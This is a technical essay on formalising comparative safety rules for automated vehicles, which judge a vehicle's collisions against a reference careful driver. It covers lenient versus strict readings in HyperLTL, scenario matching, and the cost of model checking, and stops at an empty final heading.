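An automated vehicle with a delay of 1.2 s needs a gap of 18.58 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the other car at gaps of 17 m and 18.3 m.

A reference driver with a fixed delay of 1.15 s needs 18.08 m. This driver also crashes at 17 m but stops in time at 18.3 m. If the delay can be anything from 0.75 to 1.5 s, the needed gap ranges from 14.08 to 21.58 m, and both scenarios are mixed. At 17 m the reference driver escapes with a delay of up to 1.04 s, and at 18.3 m with a delay of up to 1.17 s. The verdicts on the vehicle's two collisions are:

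| Gap | Fixed delay of 1.15 s | Range, lenient reading | Range, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | permitted | permitted | breach |
| 18.3 m | breach | permitted | breach |

Whether the vehicle passes depends on the reading. At this closing speed, the lenient reading requires it to avoid a collision only if the gap is at least 21.58 m, which it does. The strict reading requires it to avoid a collision from 14.08 m, so every collision at a gap between 14.08 m and 18.58 m is a breach. With the fixed delay, the vehicle fails by half a metre.

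*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) uses two terms from logic that fit these limits. A condition is sufficient if the old program always succeeds when the condition holds, and necessary if the condition holds whenever the old program succeeds. Here a gap of at least 21.58 m is sufficient for the reference driver to avoid the collision, and a gap of at least 14.08 m is necessary. The lenient reading tests the vehicle wherever the sufficient condition holds, and the strict reading tests it wherever the necessary condition holds. The paper uses sufficient conditions to find new faults and necessary conditions to prove that a new version has none.

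If drivers differ only in reaction delay, the lenient reading amounts to comparing with the slowest driver in the range, and the strict reading to comparing with the fastest. A regulator could then replace the range with a single delay, but this does not work if drivers also differ in what they do.

Suppose the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a broken-down lorry. The reference driver may either brake or swerve. In one scenario the lorry is too close for the driver to stop in time but the next lane is free, so only swerving avoids a collision. In another the lorry is further away but a motorcyclist occupies the next lane, so only braking avoids a collision. A driver who always brakes collides in one scenario, as does a driver who always swerves. Both scenarios are mixed, so under the lenient reading the vehicle may collide in both, which is worse than either driver. Under the strict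 reading it must avoid both collisions, which neither driver does.

An intermediate requirement would fix the driver before the scenario. It would require that, for at least one driver in the range, the vehicle avoids every collision that driver avoids. The vehicle could then have one of the two collisions but not both. The lenient formula can't express this, because it allows a different witness for every vehicle run. Olleja points out a similar problem with targets that combine several parameters. If each parameter is separately set to match a rather safe driver, meeting all of them together may be unrealistic.

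### What happens when the model allows more reactions

Adding runs to the reference driver has opposite effects on the two requirements. For every scenario *e*, let R(*e*) be the original set of runs and R⁺(*e*) a larger set that contains it.

- **Lenient:** Suppose a vehicle meets the requirement with R. Whenever it collides in a scenario *e*, some run in R(*e*) collides too. That run is also in R⁺(*e*), so the vehicle meets the requirement with R⁺. Adding runs can only weaken the lenient requirement.
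- **Strict:** Suppose a vehicle meets the requirement with R⁺. Whenever it collides in *e*, every run in R⁺(*e*) collides, including all those in R(*e*), so the vehicle meets the requirement with R. Adding runs can only strengthen the strict requirement.

In the example, moving the slow end of the reaction-time range from 1.5 to 2 s raises the lenient limit from 21.58 to 26.58 m and doesn't change the strict limit. Moving the fast end from 0.75 to 0.5 s lowers the strict limit from 14.08 to 11.58 m and doesn't change the lenient limit. If the reference model has no run for a scenario, the strict reading forbids no collisions, whereas the lenient reading forbids all of them.

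The effect is large on real crashes. In *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, Solin (2025) applied both Regulation 157 models to 13 reconstructed crashes in which a car cut in from ahead and the following vehicle hit it with its front. Model 1 avoided five of the 13. Model 2 avoided nine of the 11 crashes that remained after Solin excluded two in which it had braked more than a second before the cut-in began. If the two models count as two possible runs of one reference driver, at most five of the 13 crashes are preventable under the lenient reading and at least nine under the strict one.

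Thirteen crashes are too few for precise rates, but they show that the result can depend heavily on which drivers the model includes. Solin also simulated an idealized driver that brakes at 1 g (9.81 m/s²) as soon as the cut-in begins, and it avoided all 13. Adding this driver to the other two would make all 13 crashes preventable under the strict reading and change nothing under the lenient one. Of the 38 events that Olleja and colleagues studied, 24 end in a crash if the driver never reacts. Adding a driver that never reacts would excuse a vehicle's collision in all 24 under the lenient reading.

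A manufacturer that chooses its own reference driver, as the draft guidance for the 2026 rules allows, therefore has a reason to include slow reactions under the lenient reading and to leave out fast ones under the strict reading. Engineers who are unsure how people react often choose a wide range of reactions as a precaution. Under the lenient reading, this can weaken the requirement, because each additional slow reaction can excuse more collisions.

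Sometimes the range reflects uncertainty about a single true value. For example, careful drivers may all take about the same time to react, somewhere between 0.75 and 1.5 s, but nobody has measured it well. A vehicle that meets the strict requirement for the whole range also meets the requirement for the true value, because removing runs can only weaken the strict requirement. A vehicle that fails the lenient requirement for the whole range also fails it for the true value. If a vehicle fails the strict requirement but meets the lenient one, as in the example, the verdict stays open until someone measures the reaction time.

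### Why the strict reading needs a time limit

One vehicle run with a collision and one reference run without a collision in the same scenario are enough to refute the strict reading. The strict requirement, unlike the lenient one, is hypersafety, but only if the scenario has a time limit. Hypersafety means that every violation shows up in finitely many beginnings of runs.

Suppose the vehicle collides after 1.8 s, and the reference driver has driven for a minute in the same surroundings without a collision. The formula contains F coll_π', which is true if the reference driver crashes at any later time, such as in the second minute. No finite recording can rule out a later crash, so no finite pair of recordings proves a violation. The strict formula without a time limit is hyperliveness, because a collision can follow any recorded beginning, and a set in which every trace has a collision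 satisfies the formula.

A second problem is that the formula compares only traces with the same surroundings at every step. If two recordings match for a minute and then another car appears in only one of them, the formula no longer compares them.

The remedy is to end every scenario after *N* steps. F_N works like F_k in the previous section, and G_N means "now and for the next *N* steps":

**∀π ∀π'. (av_π ∧ F_N coll_π ∧ ref_π' ∧ G_N(env_π ↔ env_π')) → F_N coll_π'**

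This formula depends only on steps 0 to *N*. If a vehicle trace and a reference trace violate it, the violation is already present in their first steps up to *N*, and no continuation or additional trace can undo it. The bounded strict requirement is therefore hypersafety, but the lenient requirement remains hyperliveness even with such a bound.

The limit must be long enough for the reference driver's run to reach its outcome. In the 18 m case, model 1 hits the other car after about 1.88 s. If the comparison stopped at 1.8 s, model 1 would appear to have avoided the collision, and the strict reading would count this against the vehicle. In the simplified example, even a driver with a delay of 1.5 s has either crashed or matched the other car's speed after 2.82 s, so *N* = 30 is enough with steps of 0.1 s.

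### Which reading should a safety rule use?

Supporters of the strict reading can argue that a human lapse shouldn't excuse a machine. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react may have looked in the mirror at the wrong moment. This is understandable in a person, who can't look everywhere at once, but an automated vehicle can have sensors on every side. Under the lenient reading, one such glance in the model is enough to permit the vehicle's collision.

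The reply is that a model of a careful driver shouldn't contain lapses. Waymo's reference driver, for example, always has its eyes on the conflict. Without lapses, the only slow runs left are those of attentive people who needed a little longer to recognize what was happening, and a vehicle that does no worse than they do isn't careless. This works only if someone can separate lapses from ordinary slowness, and a reaction time of 1.5 s could be either. Olleja also considers a driver whose eyes are always on the threat superhuman.

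The best argument for the lenient reading is that a driver can avoid a collision by luck. A car that slows by 1 m/s ten seconds before the original crash ends up 10 m further back, and may miss the other car without any reaction to the cut-in. For this reason, Solin left out the runs in which a model braked early. Under the strict reading, a single lucky run makes the collision count as preventable, so the vehicle would have to match the best outcome that chance could give a human.

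Defenders of the strict reading can reply that engineers can remove lucky runs just as they can remove lapses. A delay of 0.75 s also isn't luck for a machine that can repeat it every time. But Olleja warns that demanding superhuman performance may delay systems that would already reduce harm overall, while a target based on average drivers may admit systems that aren't safe enough.

Both replies change the question to which runs belong in the model, so a regulator has to settle the range of reactions and the reading together. The regulator needs evidence that the slowest reaction in the range is still acceptable in a careful driver under the lenient reading, or that the fastest is fair to demand under the strict one. If the range is uncertain and probably too wide, the strict reading is the safer basis for a proof, because a proof that covers too many reactions still holds if some of them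 turn out to be unrealistic. A probabilistic reading would instead call a collision preventable if the reference driver avoids it with at least a chosen probability, such as 80%. This requires a distribution of reactions, which a nondeterministic model doesn't supply.

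## What makes two drives the same scenario when other road users react?

The comparative formula matches a reference drive with the vehicle's drive only if the surroundings are the same at every step. This works as long as other road users follow fixed paths. Real drivers respond to the car in front of them, so a reference driver that brakes also changes its surroundings.

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car joins from a slip road 20 m ahead at 15 m/s. A follower drives 11 m behind the automated vehicle at the same speed and brakes 1 s after the vehicle in front of it does. The automated vehicle doesn't brake and hits the merging car after 2 s. The reference driver brakes at 7.6 m/s² after a fixed delay of 1.15 s, so it closes 18.08 m of the 20 m gap and avoids the merging car. The follower brakes just as hard 1 s later and loses 10 m of its 11 m gap, so it also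 avoids a collision.

The collision was preventable, but the formula can't establish this. In the reference drive, the follower brakes after 2.15 s. In the vehicle's drive, the follower holds its speed until 3 s, when it responds to the crash. The surroundings therefore differ, although the follower has the same habits in both drives. Under the lenient reading, the vehicle has no witness and fails, but it would also fail at a gap of 15 m, where the reference driver crashes too. Under the strict reading, the vehicle passes because no reference drive has matching surroundings.

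Repairing the formula requires deciding what stays the same in both drives. This could be the other road users' movements, their way of reacting, or only the state in which the conflict begins. In the patterns below, av is the automated vehicle and ref is a reference driver with a single reaction, so the lenient and strict readings are equivalent.

### Replaying recorded movements

An assessor can replay the movements *m* of the other road users, whatever the reference driver does:

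*For every starting state s and every recording m: if av collides in (s, m), then ref collides in (s, m).*

The simulations in Regulation 157 do this with the other car, and the HyperLTL formula expresses it.

In the merging example, the replayed follower continues at 25 m/s and reaches the braking reference driver after about 2.9 s. If the simulation counts this contact, the reference driver has collided too, which excuses the automated vehicle on the basis of a simulated follower that did not respond to braking. If the simulation ignores contacts from behind, the follower passes through the braking car, and hard braking carries no risk for the reference driver.

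*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles. A test vehicle has right of way, but its safety driver takes over and yields, so another car goes first. When engineers later simulate the software without the safety driver, the test vehicle keeps going, and the replayed car now appears to violate the test vehicle's right of way. The simulation is a useful test of evasive braking, but it isn't evidence that the other car's driver would have caused a conflict, since that driver may have gone first only because the test vehicle yielded.

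Replay is less of a problem for an abrupt cut-in, because the driver cutting in has little time to respond to the car behind. It is least suitable for following drivers and for people negotiating who goes first.

### Keeping the other drivers' policies the same

A policy is a function from what a road user has seen so far to what it does next. The follower's policy in the example is to brake 1 s after the car ahead does. The requirement then compares the two drivers under the same policies σ:

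*For every starting state s and every choice of policies σ: if av collides in (s, σ), then ref collides in (s, σ).*

The follower may now move differently in the two drives, as long as the same policy produces both movements. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) defines a hypothetical drive by its road users, their policies, the equations of motion, the starting state and the duration. Replay is a special case in which a policy repeats the recorded behaviour and ignores everything else.

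Nobody can observe a road user's policy directly. A recording of a follower that never had to brake doesn't show how quickly it would have braked. The assessor therefore needs a model of the follower as well as of the reference driver. The choice of follower model affects the verdict, because more collisions count as preventable if the model assumes an attentive follower.

Roy-Singh and colleagues model the responding driver with a probability distribution over reaction times and other parameters. They add up the resulting collision probabilities over more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions, and the total is within 1% of the actual number of collisions. This is good evidence that the model predicts the total accurately, but weaker evidence for a per-scenario rule, because errors in individual scenarios can cancel out.

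Zanardi and colleagues measure how much other road users can misbehave before a collision becomes likely. If they don't know the automated vehicle's policy, they calculate a lower bound by assuming that it doesn't react and an upper bound by assuming the best possible reaction. An assessor who doesn't know the follower's policy could likewise try the slowest and fastest plausible followers. If the verdict is the same for both and for those in between, the exact policy doesn't matter.

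### Keeping only the starting state the same

The assessor can also fix only the positions and speeds at the start of the conflict and allow every later behaviour that the model permits. This requires another choice of quantifier:

- **Some behaviour excuses:** *For every s: if av collides in (s, σ) for some σ, then ref collides in (s, σ′) for some σ′.*
- **Every behaviour must excuse:** *For every s: if av collides in (s, σ) for some σ, then ref collides in (s, σ′) for every σ′.*

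Suppose followers can take between 0.5 and 2 s to react. The reference driver escapes if the follower's delay is below 1.1 s, because the follower loses 10 m of its gap for every second of delay. The verdicts on the automated vehicle's collision depend on what stays the same:

| Follower's actual delay | Same movements (replay) | Same policy | Same state, some behaviour excuses | Same state, every behaviour must excuse |
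|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | permitted | breach | permitted | breach |
| 1.5 s | permitted | permitted | permitted | breach |

The replay column assumes that contacts from behind count. Both state-based requirements have serious weaknesses. The "some behaviour" version lets a vehicle that never brakes hit the merging car, because an inattentive follower might have hit the reference driver. Under the "every behaviour" version, even a vehicle that drives exactly like the reference driver can fail if a slow-reacting follower hits it, because the reference driver would have escaped with a faster-reacting one.

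### Why HyperLTL can't compare policies directly

A trace records what the follower did, but not what it would have done if the car ahead had braked. The vehicle's traces in the two rows of the table are identical up to the crash, even though the followers have different policies.

If there are only a few policies, the model's designers can number them and store the number in the scenario. For example, four true-or-false facts can encode sixteen possible delays. The formula then requires the two traces to have the same starting state and policy number, and no longer requires the same movements. This doesn't scale to arbitrary policies. A follower that sees only whether the brake lights ahead are on or off can face 2,046 different histories within ten steps. If it can either brake or not after each one, it has 2^2046 possible policies.

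HyperLTL can still check whether two traces are compatible with a common policy. Let seen stand for everything that others can see of the car, such as its position, speed and brake lights. The operator W works like U, except that *a* W *b* is also true if *a* holds forever. The following condition replaces G(env_π ↔ env_π'):

**(env_π ↔ env_π') ∧ (X(env_π ↔ env_π') W ¬(seen_π ↔ seen_π'))**

The surroundings must start out the same in both drives and stay the same until the other road users have seen a difference between the drives. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) uses a condition of this form to define a policy, which it calls a strategy, that acts only on what it can observe. The condition rules out the absurd result above, because a vehicle that drives exactly like the reference driver never gives the follower a reason to behave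 differently. But once the brake lights differ, the condition allows any response, so one must again choose between "some behaviour" and "every behaviour".

HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced together with HyperLTL, suits the state-based comparison better. Its quantifiers can appear later in a formula as well as at the start, and a path chosen later starts from the current state of the most recently chosen path instead of from the beginning. Clarkson and colleagues give an example with no HyperLTL equivalent, in which an observer can infer a program's first arbitrary choice but not its second.

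For driving, the model has to allow the reference driver to take over when the conflict starts. The version in which some behaviour excuses is then:

**∀π. G av_π → G((start_π ∧ F coll_π) → ∃π'. (X G ref_π' ∧ F coll_π'))**

Whenever a conflict during the automated vehicle's drive ends in a collision, there must be a continuation from the state where the conflict started in which the reference driver takes over and also collides.

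HyperATL* formulas can also specify which agents make which choices. The expression ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π means that the agents in A have a strategy such that every resulting path π satisfies the rest of the formula. A regulator could use this to count a collision as preventable only if the reference driver has a way of reacting that keeps it safe whatever the others do. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021), which introduced the logic, also allows the paths to come from different models, so the vehicle and the reference driver can each have their own. But according to *HyperATL\** (2022), the agents choose each strategy after the earlier paths are fixed, so a formula can't require the follower to use one policy in both drives. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) lets several agents share a strategy, but only on the same path.

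Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, provide what is missing. Their logic, HyperSL, gives names to strategies, and a formula can use the same one on several paths. With *x* for the other road users' policy, the policy-based requirement becomes:

**∀x. (F coll_π → F coll_π') [π: (av, x), π': (ref, x)]**

This assumes that the model fixes what av and ref do. But strategies in HyperSL can depend on the complete state, including whether av or ref is driving. The same policy could then brake for the automated vehicle and ram the reference driver. The condition from the 2025 paper prevents this by limiting *x* to what other road users can see.

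Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that model checking for HyperSL is undecidable. Their algorithm covers a fragment in which each strategy appears on only one path, so the shared *x* falls outside it. The requirement may still be checkable in particular cases, for example by numbering a few policies.

### Counterfactuals and similar traces

The philosopher David Lewis analysed statements such as "if a careful driver had been at the wheel, there would have been no collision" by comparing possible worlds. Roughly, the statement is true if, among the worlds with a careful driver, none of those most similar to the actual world has a collision. "There might have been no collision" requires only that at least one of those most similar worlds has no collision. The lenient reading corresponds to "would" and the strict reading to "might".

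Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, apply this analysis to traces. In one of their definitions of similarity, the user chooses a set of facts. Trace A is then at least as close to the original as trace B if, at every step, B differs from the original on every chosen fact on which A does. Two traces can be incomparable under this definition, for example if one differs on a chosen fact only at step 3 and the other only at step 4. Lewis's theory requires any two worlds to be comparable, so Finkbeiner and Siber add operators for cases where traces aren't.

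The choice of facts determines what counts as the same scenario. If the chosen facts describe the follower's speed during the first 2.9 s of the merging example, the closest reference drives are those in which the follower doesn't brake during this time, and in all of them it hits the reference driver. Matching on speed therefore selects drives with an inattentive follower, even if the actual one was attentive. If the chosen facts record the follower's reaction delay instead, the follower keeps its actual policy in the closest drives.

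There may also be no closest trace. Suppose the driver had braked before a certain moment. Because time is continuous, any braking time before that moment is followed by a slightly later one, still before it, that is closer to what actually happened. Lewis's definition handles this by requiring that some world with the stated change has the stated result, and that every closer world with that change has it too.

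### Remorse-free dominance

*Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) proposed a way to compare control strategies that sometimes fail. Strategy *t* remorse-freely dominates strategy *s* if, for every sequence of disturbances and every run of *t* under them, some run of *s* under the same disturbances does no better. This definition has the same forall-exists form as the lenient reading if *t* is the automated vehicle's strategy, *s* is the reference driver's, and the only objective is to avoid collisions.

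Damm and Finkbeiner separate disturbances, which the system can't influence, from facts about the environment that it can influence, and require only the disturbances to match. In their driver-assistance example, disturbances include obstacles and sudden tyre damage, but not a warning signal or whether the car is safe. In the merging example, the merging car would be a disturbance, but the follower's braking would not. When they check whether a strategy stays dominant under every refinement of the model, they also require that the environment respond differently only after the system has acted differently.

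Damm and Finkbeiner defend the forall-exists form with the example of an aircraft approaching an airport in strong wind shear. Without a wind-shear sensor, the autopilot attempts to land and either succeeds by luck or crashes. With the sensor, it aborts the approach. They argue that the informed strategy should dominate, even though the uninformed one might have led to a safe landing. The same argument from luck supports the lenient reading.

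A dominant strategy must do at least as well as every alternative, while the comparative rule uses a single reference driver. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, define dominance for each fixed sequence of inputs, which corresponds to replay. A dominant strategy may fail on a sequence only if every other strategy would fail too. On the road, this standard would be much stricter than comparison with a careful human, because some strategy might have avoided the failure by slowing down for no reason.

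Under replay, two systems can also wait for each other forever without either being to blame, given what the other does. In Finkbeiner and Passing's example, each of two processes must eventually send a message, but each waits for the other to go first. Two automated vehicles at a narrow bridge could do the same. For safety properties such as avoiding collisions, however, combining two dominant strategies always gives a dominant strategy for the pair.

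Other work on automatic strategy design compares strategies against the same environment policies. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every permitted environment policy and better against at least one. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a version that also covers every starting state.

### When should the comparison start?

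A careful driver might never have got into the conflict. In the earlier merging example, suppose the gap is 15 m and there is no follower. If the comparison starts at the merge, the reference driver takes over at 25 m/s, needs 18.08 m and crashes, so the requirement permits the automated vehicle's collision.

If the scenario starts 5 s earlier, when the car on the slip road first comes into view, a careful driver might ease off to 24 m/s and be 5 m further back when the car merges. The gap is then 20 m and the closing speed is 9 m/s, so the driver needs only about 15.7 m to avoid a collision. The reference driver avoids the collision, so the automated vehicle has broken the rule.

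Small shifts in the starting point can also change the result. If the original gap is 20 m and the comparison starts when the car merges, the requirement is breached. If the comparison starts half a second later and the reaction time begins only then, the remaining gap is 15 m and the collision is permitted. Roy-Singh and colleagues warn that reaction-time models are very sensitive to how the start of the reaction time is defined. It can start when the driver has seen enough to recognize the conflict, or when an all-knowing observer would say the conflict began. Under the second definition, measured reaction times can be negative because drivers sometimes respond to earlier cues.

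A late start also excuses bad driving before the conflict. Suppose an automated vehicle follows another car at 25 m/s with a gap of 10 m, which is closer than a careful driver would follow, and the car ahead brakes to a standstill at 7.6 m/s². A reference driver that takes over when the braking starts and brakes equally hard after a delay of 1.15 s would need a gap of 28.75 m to stop in time. It also crashes, so the rule permits the automated vehicle's collision.

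The earlier the comparison begins, the more the two drives diverge and the harder it is to say what the other road users would have done. If it begins at the start of the journey, a driver who sets off a little more slowly may never meet the merging car, so almost any collision counts as preventable, mostly by luck.

Quantifying over starting moments doesn't solve the problem. If the vehicle is excused whenever there is at least one moment from which the reference driver would also crash, every high-speed collision is excused, because nobody can prevent one 0.1 s before impact. If the reference driver has to crash from every earlier moment, the comparison has the same problems as one with an early start.

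*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) describes a way to judge a strategy at each point of a drive by assigning a value to every history. A history is winning if the agent can still guarantee its goal from there. A best-effort strategy achieves the highest possible value from every history it can reach. A vehicle that gives up a safe following distance fails this test before the car ahead brakes, even if its emergency braking is perfect. But the test compares the vehicle with the best possible strategy, which may be far better than a careful human.

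A more practical solution for a comparative rule is to start the comparison when a careful driver could first recognize the particular hazard, and to regulate speed and following distance separately, with limits that an assessor can check on the vehicle's own trace. The start should depend only on what was visible on the road, because starting when the vehicle detects the hazard would favor vehicles that detect it late.

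## What does it cost to check the requirement on a finite model?

A model checker can check the comparative requirement for every scenario in a model if the model has finitely many states and time advances in steps. The running time depends on how the requirement is read. Under the strict reading, the algorithm looks for a pair of drives, one by the vehicle and one by the reference driver, that breaks the requirement. Under the lenient reading, it has to show that none of the drives open to the reference driver matches the vehicle's collision, which can take exponentially longer. Both checks assume, as Regulation 157 does, that the other road users move in the same way whoever is driving.

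### Inclusion and disjointness

An environment sequence records the env facts step by step, so each scenario has exactly one. Both readings compare sets of these sequences:

- **C_av** contains every sequence on which at least one run of the vehicle collides.
- **C_ref** contains every sequence on which at least one run of the reference driver collides.
- **S_ref** contains every sequence on which at least one run of the reference driver avoids a collision.

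The lenient reading requires C_av ⊆ C_ref, meaning that the reference driver may crash on every sequence on which the vehicle may crash. Computer scientists call a set of sequences a language, so this is a language inclusion problem. The strict reading requires C_av ∩ S_ref = ∅, meaning that no sequence allows both a vehicle crash and an escape by the reference driver.

In a variation on the broken-down lorry example, the lorry stands in the automated vehicle's lane and a second car drives slightly ahead in the next lane. The reference driver must brake or swerve at once. One step later, the second car either stays in its lane or crosses in front of the vehicle to reach an exit. If it stays, a driver who braked stops in time, but one who swerved hits it. If it crosses, a driver who braked hits it, but one who swerved gets past. The automated vehicle neither brakes nor swerves, and it crashes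 in both cases, into the lorry or the second car.

Here all three sets contain both sequences. C_av is included in C_ref, so the vehicle meets the lenient requirement, but C_av also overlaps S_ref, so the vehicle violates the strict one.

If the reference driver has exactly one run per scenario, like the two driver models in Regulation 157, the strict and lenient readings are equivalent. The algorithm for the strict reading, which takes less computation, can then check both.

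The grace period in the corrected formula links the times of the two collisions, so the only change needed is for the sequences to also record when the vehicle first makes contact.

### Searching pairs of states for the strict reading

For the strict reading, the algorithm runs the two drivers in parallel through the same surroundings:

1. Form combined states, each with one state of the vehicle, one state of the reference driver and the surroundings they share.
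2. Start from every combined state in which both drivers have the same position and speed.
3. Advance one step at a time. The other road users make any move the model allows, and each driver reacts in any way its own model allows.
4. Stop at the time limit. If the search has reached a state in which the vehicle has crashed and the reference driver hasn't, the path to that state gives two drives that break the requirement. Otherwise, the vehicle meets it.

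Checking the requirement on a finite model is an ordinary graph search. Finkbeiner describes the same construction for hardware, where several copies of a circuit run next to a small monitoring circuit that detects violations. A standard model checker can then search the combined circuit for violations.

### Tracking sets of states for the lenient reading

Since one crash-free reference drive doesn't refute the lenient requirement, the algorithm has to follow all the reference driver's possible reactions at once. If scenarios have a time limit, it can record the set of states the driver could be in after each step of the environment sequence.

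In the lorry example, this set is {braking, swerving} after the first step. It then becomes {stopped, crashed} if the second car stays in its lane, or {crashed, past the lorry} if that car crosses. Both final sets contain a crash, so both of the vehicle's collisions have a witness. A violation would be a sequence on which the vehicle crashes and the final set contains no crash.

A reference driver with *m* states has 2^*m* possible sets of states, which is where the exponential cost comes from.

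Runs without a time limit need Büchi automata. These are finite machines that read an infinite sequence and accept it if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The general algorithm for the lenient formula has four steps:

1. Translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads a vehicle trace and a reference trace together.
2. Combine it with the reference driver's model and then delete the reference trace from its input, which is called projection. The new automaton accepts a vehicle trace exactly if a witness exists.
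3. Build the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the vehicle traces without a witness.
4. Combine the complement with the vehicle's model. If the result accepts any trace, that trace is a violation.

The exponential growth happens in the third step. *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presented the first tool that handles every HyperLTL formula in this way. The tool can replace the last two steps with an inclusion check, which tests whether the automaton from the second step accepts every trace of the vehicle's model. In the worst case this takes no less computation, but inclusion checkers can often find the answer without building the whole complement.

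### How the cost grows with the model

Finkbeiner's survey lists how hard model checking is as the model grows and the formula stays the same. For the comparative requirement, the results are:

| Shape of the model | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | L | L |
| Graph without cycles | NL | coNP |
| Any finite graph | NL | PSPACE |

L and NL are classes of problems that can be solved with very little memory, enough to store a fixed number of positions in the model. An NL algorithm may also guess which way to go next, so it can find a path in a graph while storing only its current position. Problems in both classes can be solved in polynomial time.

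PSPACE allows memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model. The lenient check is in PSPACE because a subset of the *m* reference states takes only *m* bits to store, and the algorithm can discard each subset once it has computed the next. But it may have to go through exponentially many subsets. Language inclusion is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

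If every state in a driving model with a time limit includes the current step number, the model has no cycles except at the final states, which repeat forever. A vehicle run can then have no more steps than the model has states. Given such a run, a computer can follow the set of possible reference states along it in polynomial time and check whether any is a crash. Checking the lenient requirement is therefore in coNP, which means that every violation has evidence that is quick to check, although it may be slow to find.

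In a tree, each state has only one possible history, so the algorithm can compare the branches directly. This takes little computation relative to the size of the tree, but the tree may be enormous. If the other car has two options at each of 30 steps, the tree has more than two billion states.

### Why undecidable satisfiability is no obstacle

Clarkson and colleagues proved that model checking, which means determining whether the traces of a given model satisfy a formula, is decidable on finite models for every HyperLTL formula. This includes the lenient requirement, even though Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that satisfiability is undecidable for forall-exists formulas. Satisfiability is the problem of determining whether some set of traces satisfies a formula, with no model given.

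In satisfiability checking, a forall-exists formula can require a further trace for every trace already in the set, and so force the set to be infinite. Finkbeiner and Hahn use this to encode Post's correspondence problem, a string-matching puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Model checking differs because a finite graph already describes all the traces, even if there are infinitely many.

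*HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2025) established more exactly how hard the satisfiability problem is. No procedure can confirm every satisfiable formula, even if it is allowed to run forever on the others. The comparative formula itself is clearly satisfiable, since a set consisting of one crash-free vehicle trace has no collision to excuse.

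Satisfiability matters when somebody compares two rules without a particular vehicle in mind. For example, a regulator might ask whether every system that meets one version of the lenient rule also meets another. This means asking whether any set of traces satisfies the first formula and violates the second, and no algorithm can decide this for all forall-exists formulas. Finkbeiner and Hahn show that the question is decidable if both rules use only "for all" quantifiers, as the strict reading does.

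### How many states a cut-in needs

Even a small model of a cut-in has many states. Suppose it distinguishes 200 gaps, half a metre apart, 60 speeds for the vehicle, 60 speeds for the other car and 20 lateral positions:

*200 × 60 × 60 × 20 = 14.4 million states.*

The reference driver shares the other car's speed and lateral position but needs its own gap and speed, which gives 200 × 60 = 12,000 combinations:

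*14.4 million × 12,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ combined states.*

Placing the two models side by side, with the labels av and ref, keeps the input at 28.8 million states, but the search still has to cover the pairs. Storing one bit per pair to mark whether the search has visited it would take 21.6 GB.

The real number of pairs is higher. Model 1 needs a timer for the 1.75 s its driver takes to perceive the risk, move to the brake and build up deceleration. With steps of 0.1 s, this multiplies the count by almost 20. The grid is also too coarse for slow approaches. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.2 m per step, which rounds to zero, so the cars would never meet. Halving the spacing of both gaps, all three speeds and the lateral position multiplies the count by 64. A follower that reacts to the car ahead needs its own gap and speed in each of the two drives, which raises the original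 count from 1.7 × 10¹¹ to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

All of this work comes before any exponential step. For each state of the surroundings, the lenient check has to distinguish, in the worst case, 2^12,000 sets of reference states, a number with more than 3,600 digits.

Plausible driver models produce far fewer sets. A driver with one of eight possible reaction delays and no other choices can be in at most eight states at any point in a given environment sequence. In a simple cut-in, the algorithm doesn't need sets, because it can compare the vehicle with only the slowest-reacting of these drivers. Exponential growth in the number of sets becomes a serious problem when the driver can choose repeatedly, for example how hard to brake at every step.

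### Bounded model checking

A model checker can work directly with the bits that encode the states instead of listing the states one by one. Each of the 1.7 × 10¹¹ pairs fits into 39 bits, 25 for the vehicle and its surroundings and 14 for the reference driver's gap and speed. The first bounded model checker for HyperLTL, developed by Hsu and colleagues, gives each bit a separate variable at every step up to a chosen bound and turns the requirement into one large logical formula.

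A bound of 30 steps gives 31 moments, counting the start, and so 775 variables for the vehicle's drive and 434 for the reference driver's. The lenient requirement becomes a quantified Boolean formula (QBF). The formula is true exactly when, for every assignment to the 775 variables that describes a vehicle drive with a collision, some assignment to the other 434 describes a reference drive with a collision in the same surroundings. A QBF solver decides whether the formula is true.

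For the strict reading, the solver only has to look for a counterexample, a single choice of values for all 1,209 variables. This is a SAT problem, which means deciding whether a formula without alternating quantifiers has a solution. Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that QBF is much harder and has fewer industrial-strength tools.

*HyperQB* (Hsu, Bonakdarpour and Sánchez, 2021) presents a tool with two modes. One looks for bugs by testing the negated formula, and the other looks for witnesses by testing the original.

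If runs can continue past the bound, the result depends on an assumption about the remaining steps. A requirement that holds even on the pessimistic assumption is true, and one that fails even on the optimistic assumption is false. If it fails on the pessimistic assumption but holds on the optimistic one, the check is inconclusive, however long the tool runs. Beutner and Finkbeiner give this as a reason to prefer complete methods. The problem doesn't arise if every run ends after a fixed number of steps, which they consider often unrealistic for systems meant to keep running. But a cut-in test does end, and the comparative requirement already needs a time limit for other reasons. Bounded model checking therefore suits this problem better than it suits most examples in the literature.

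### What current tools can handle

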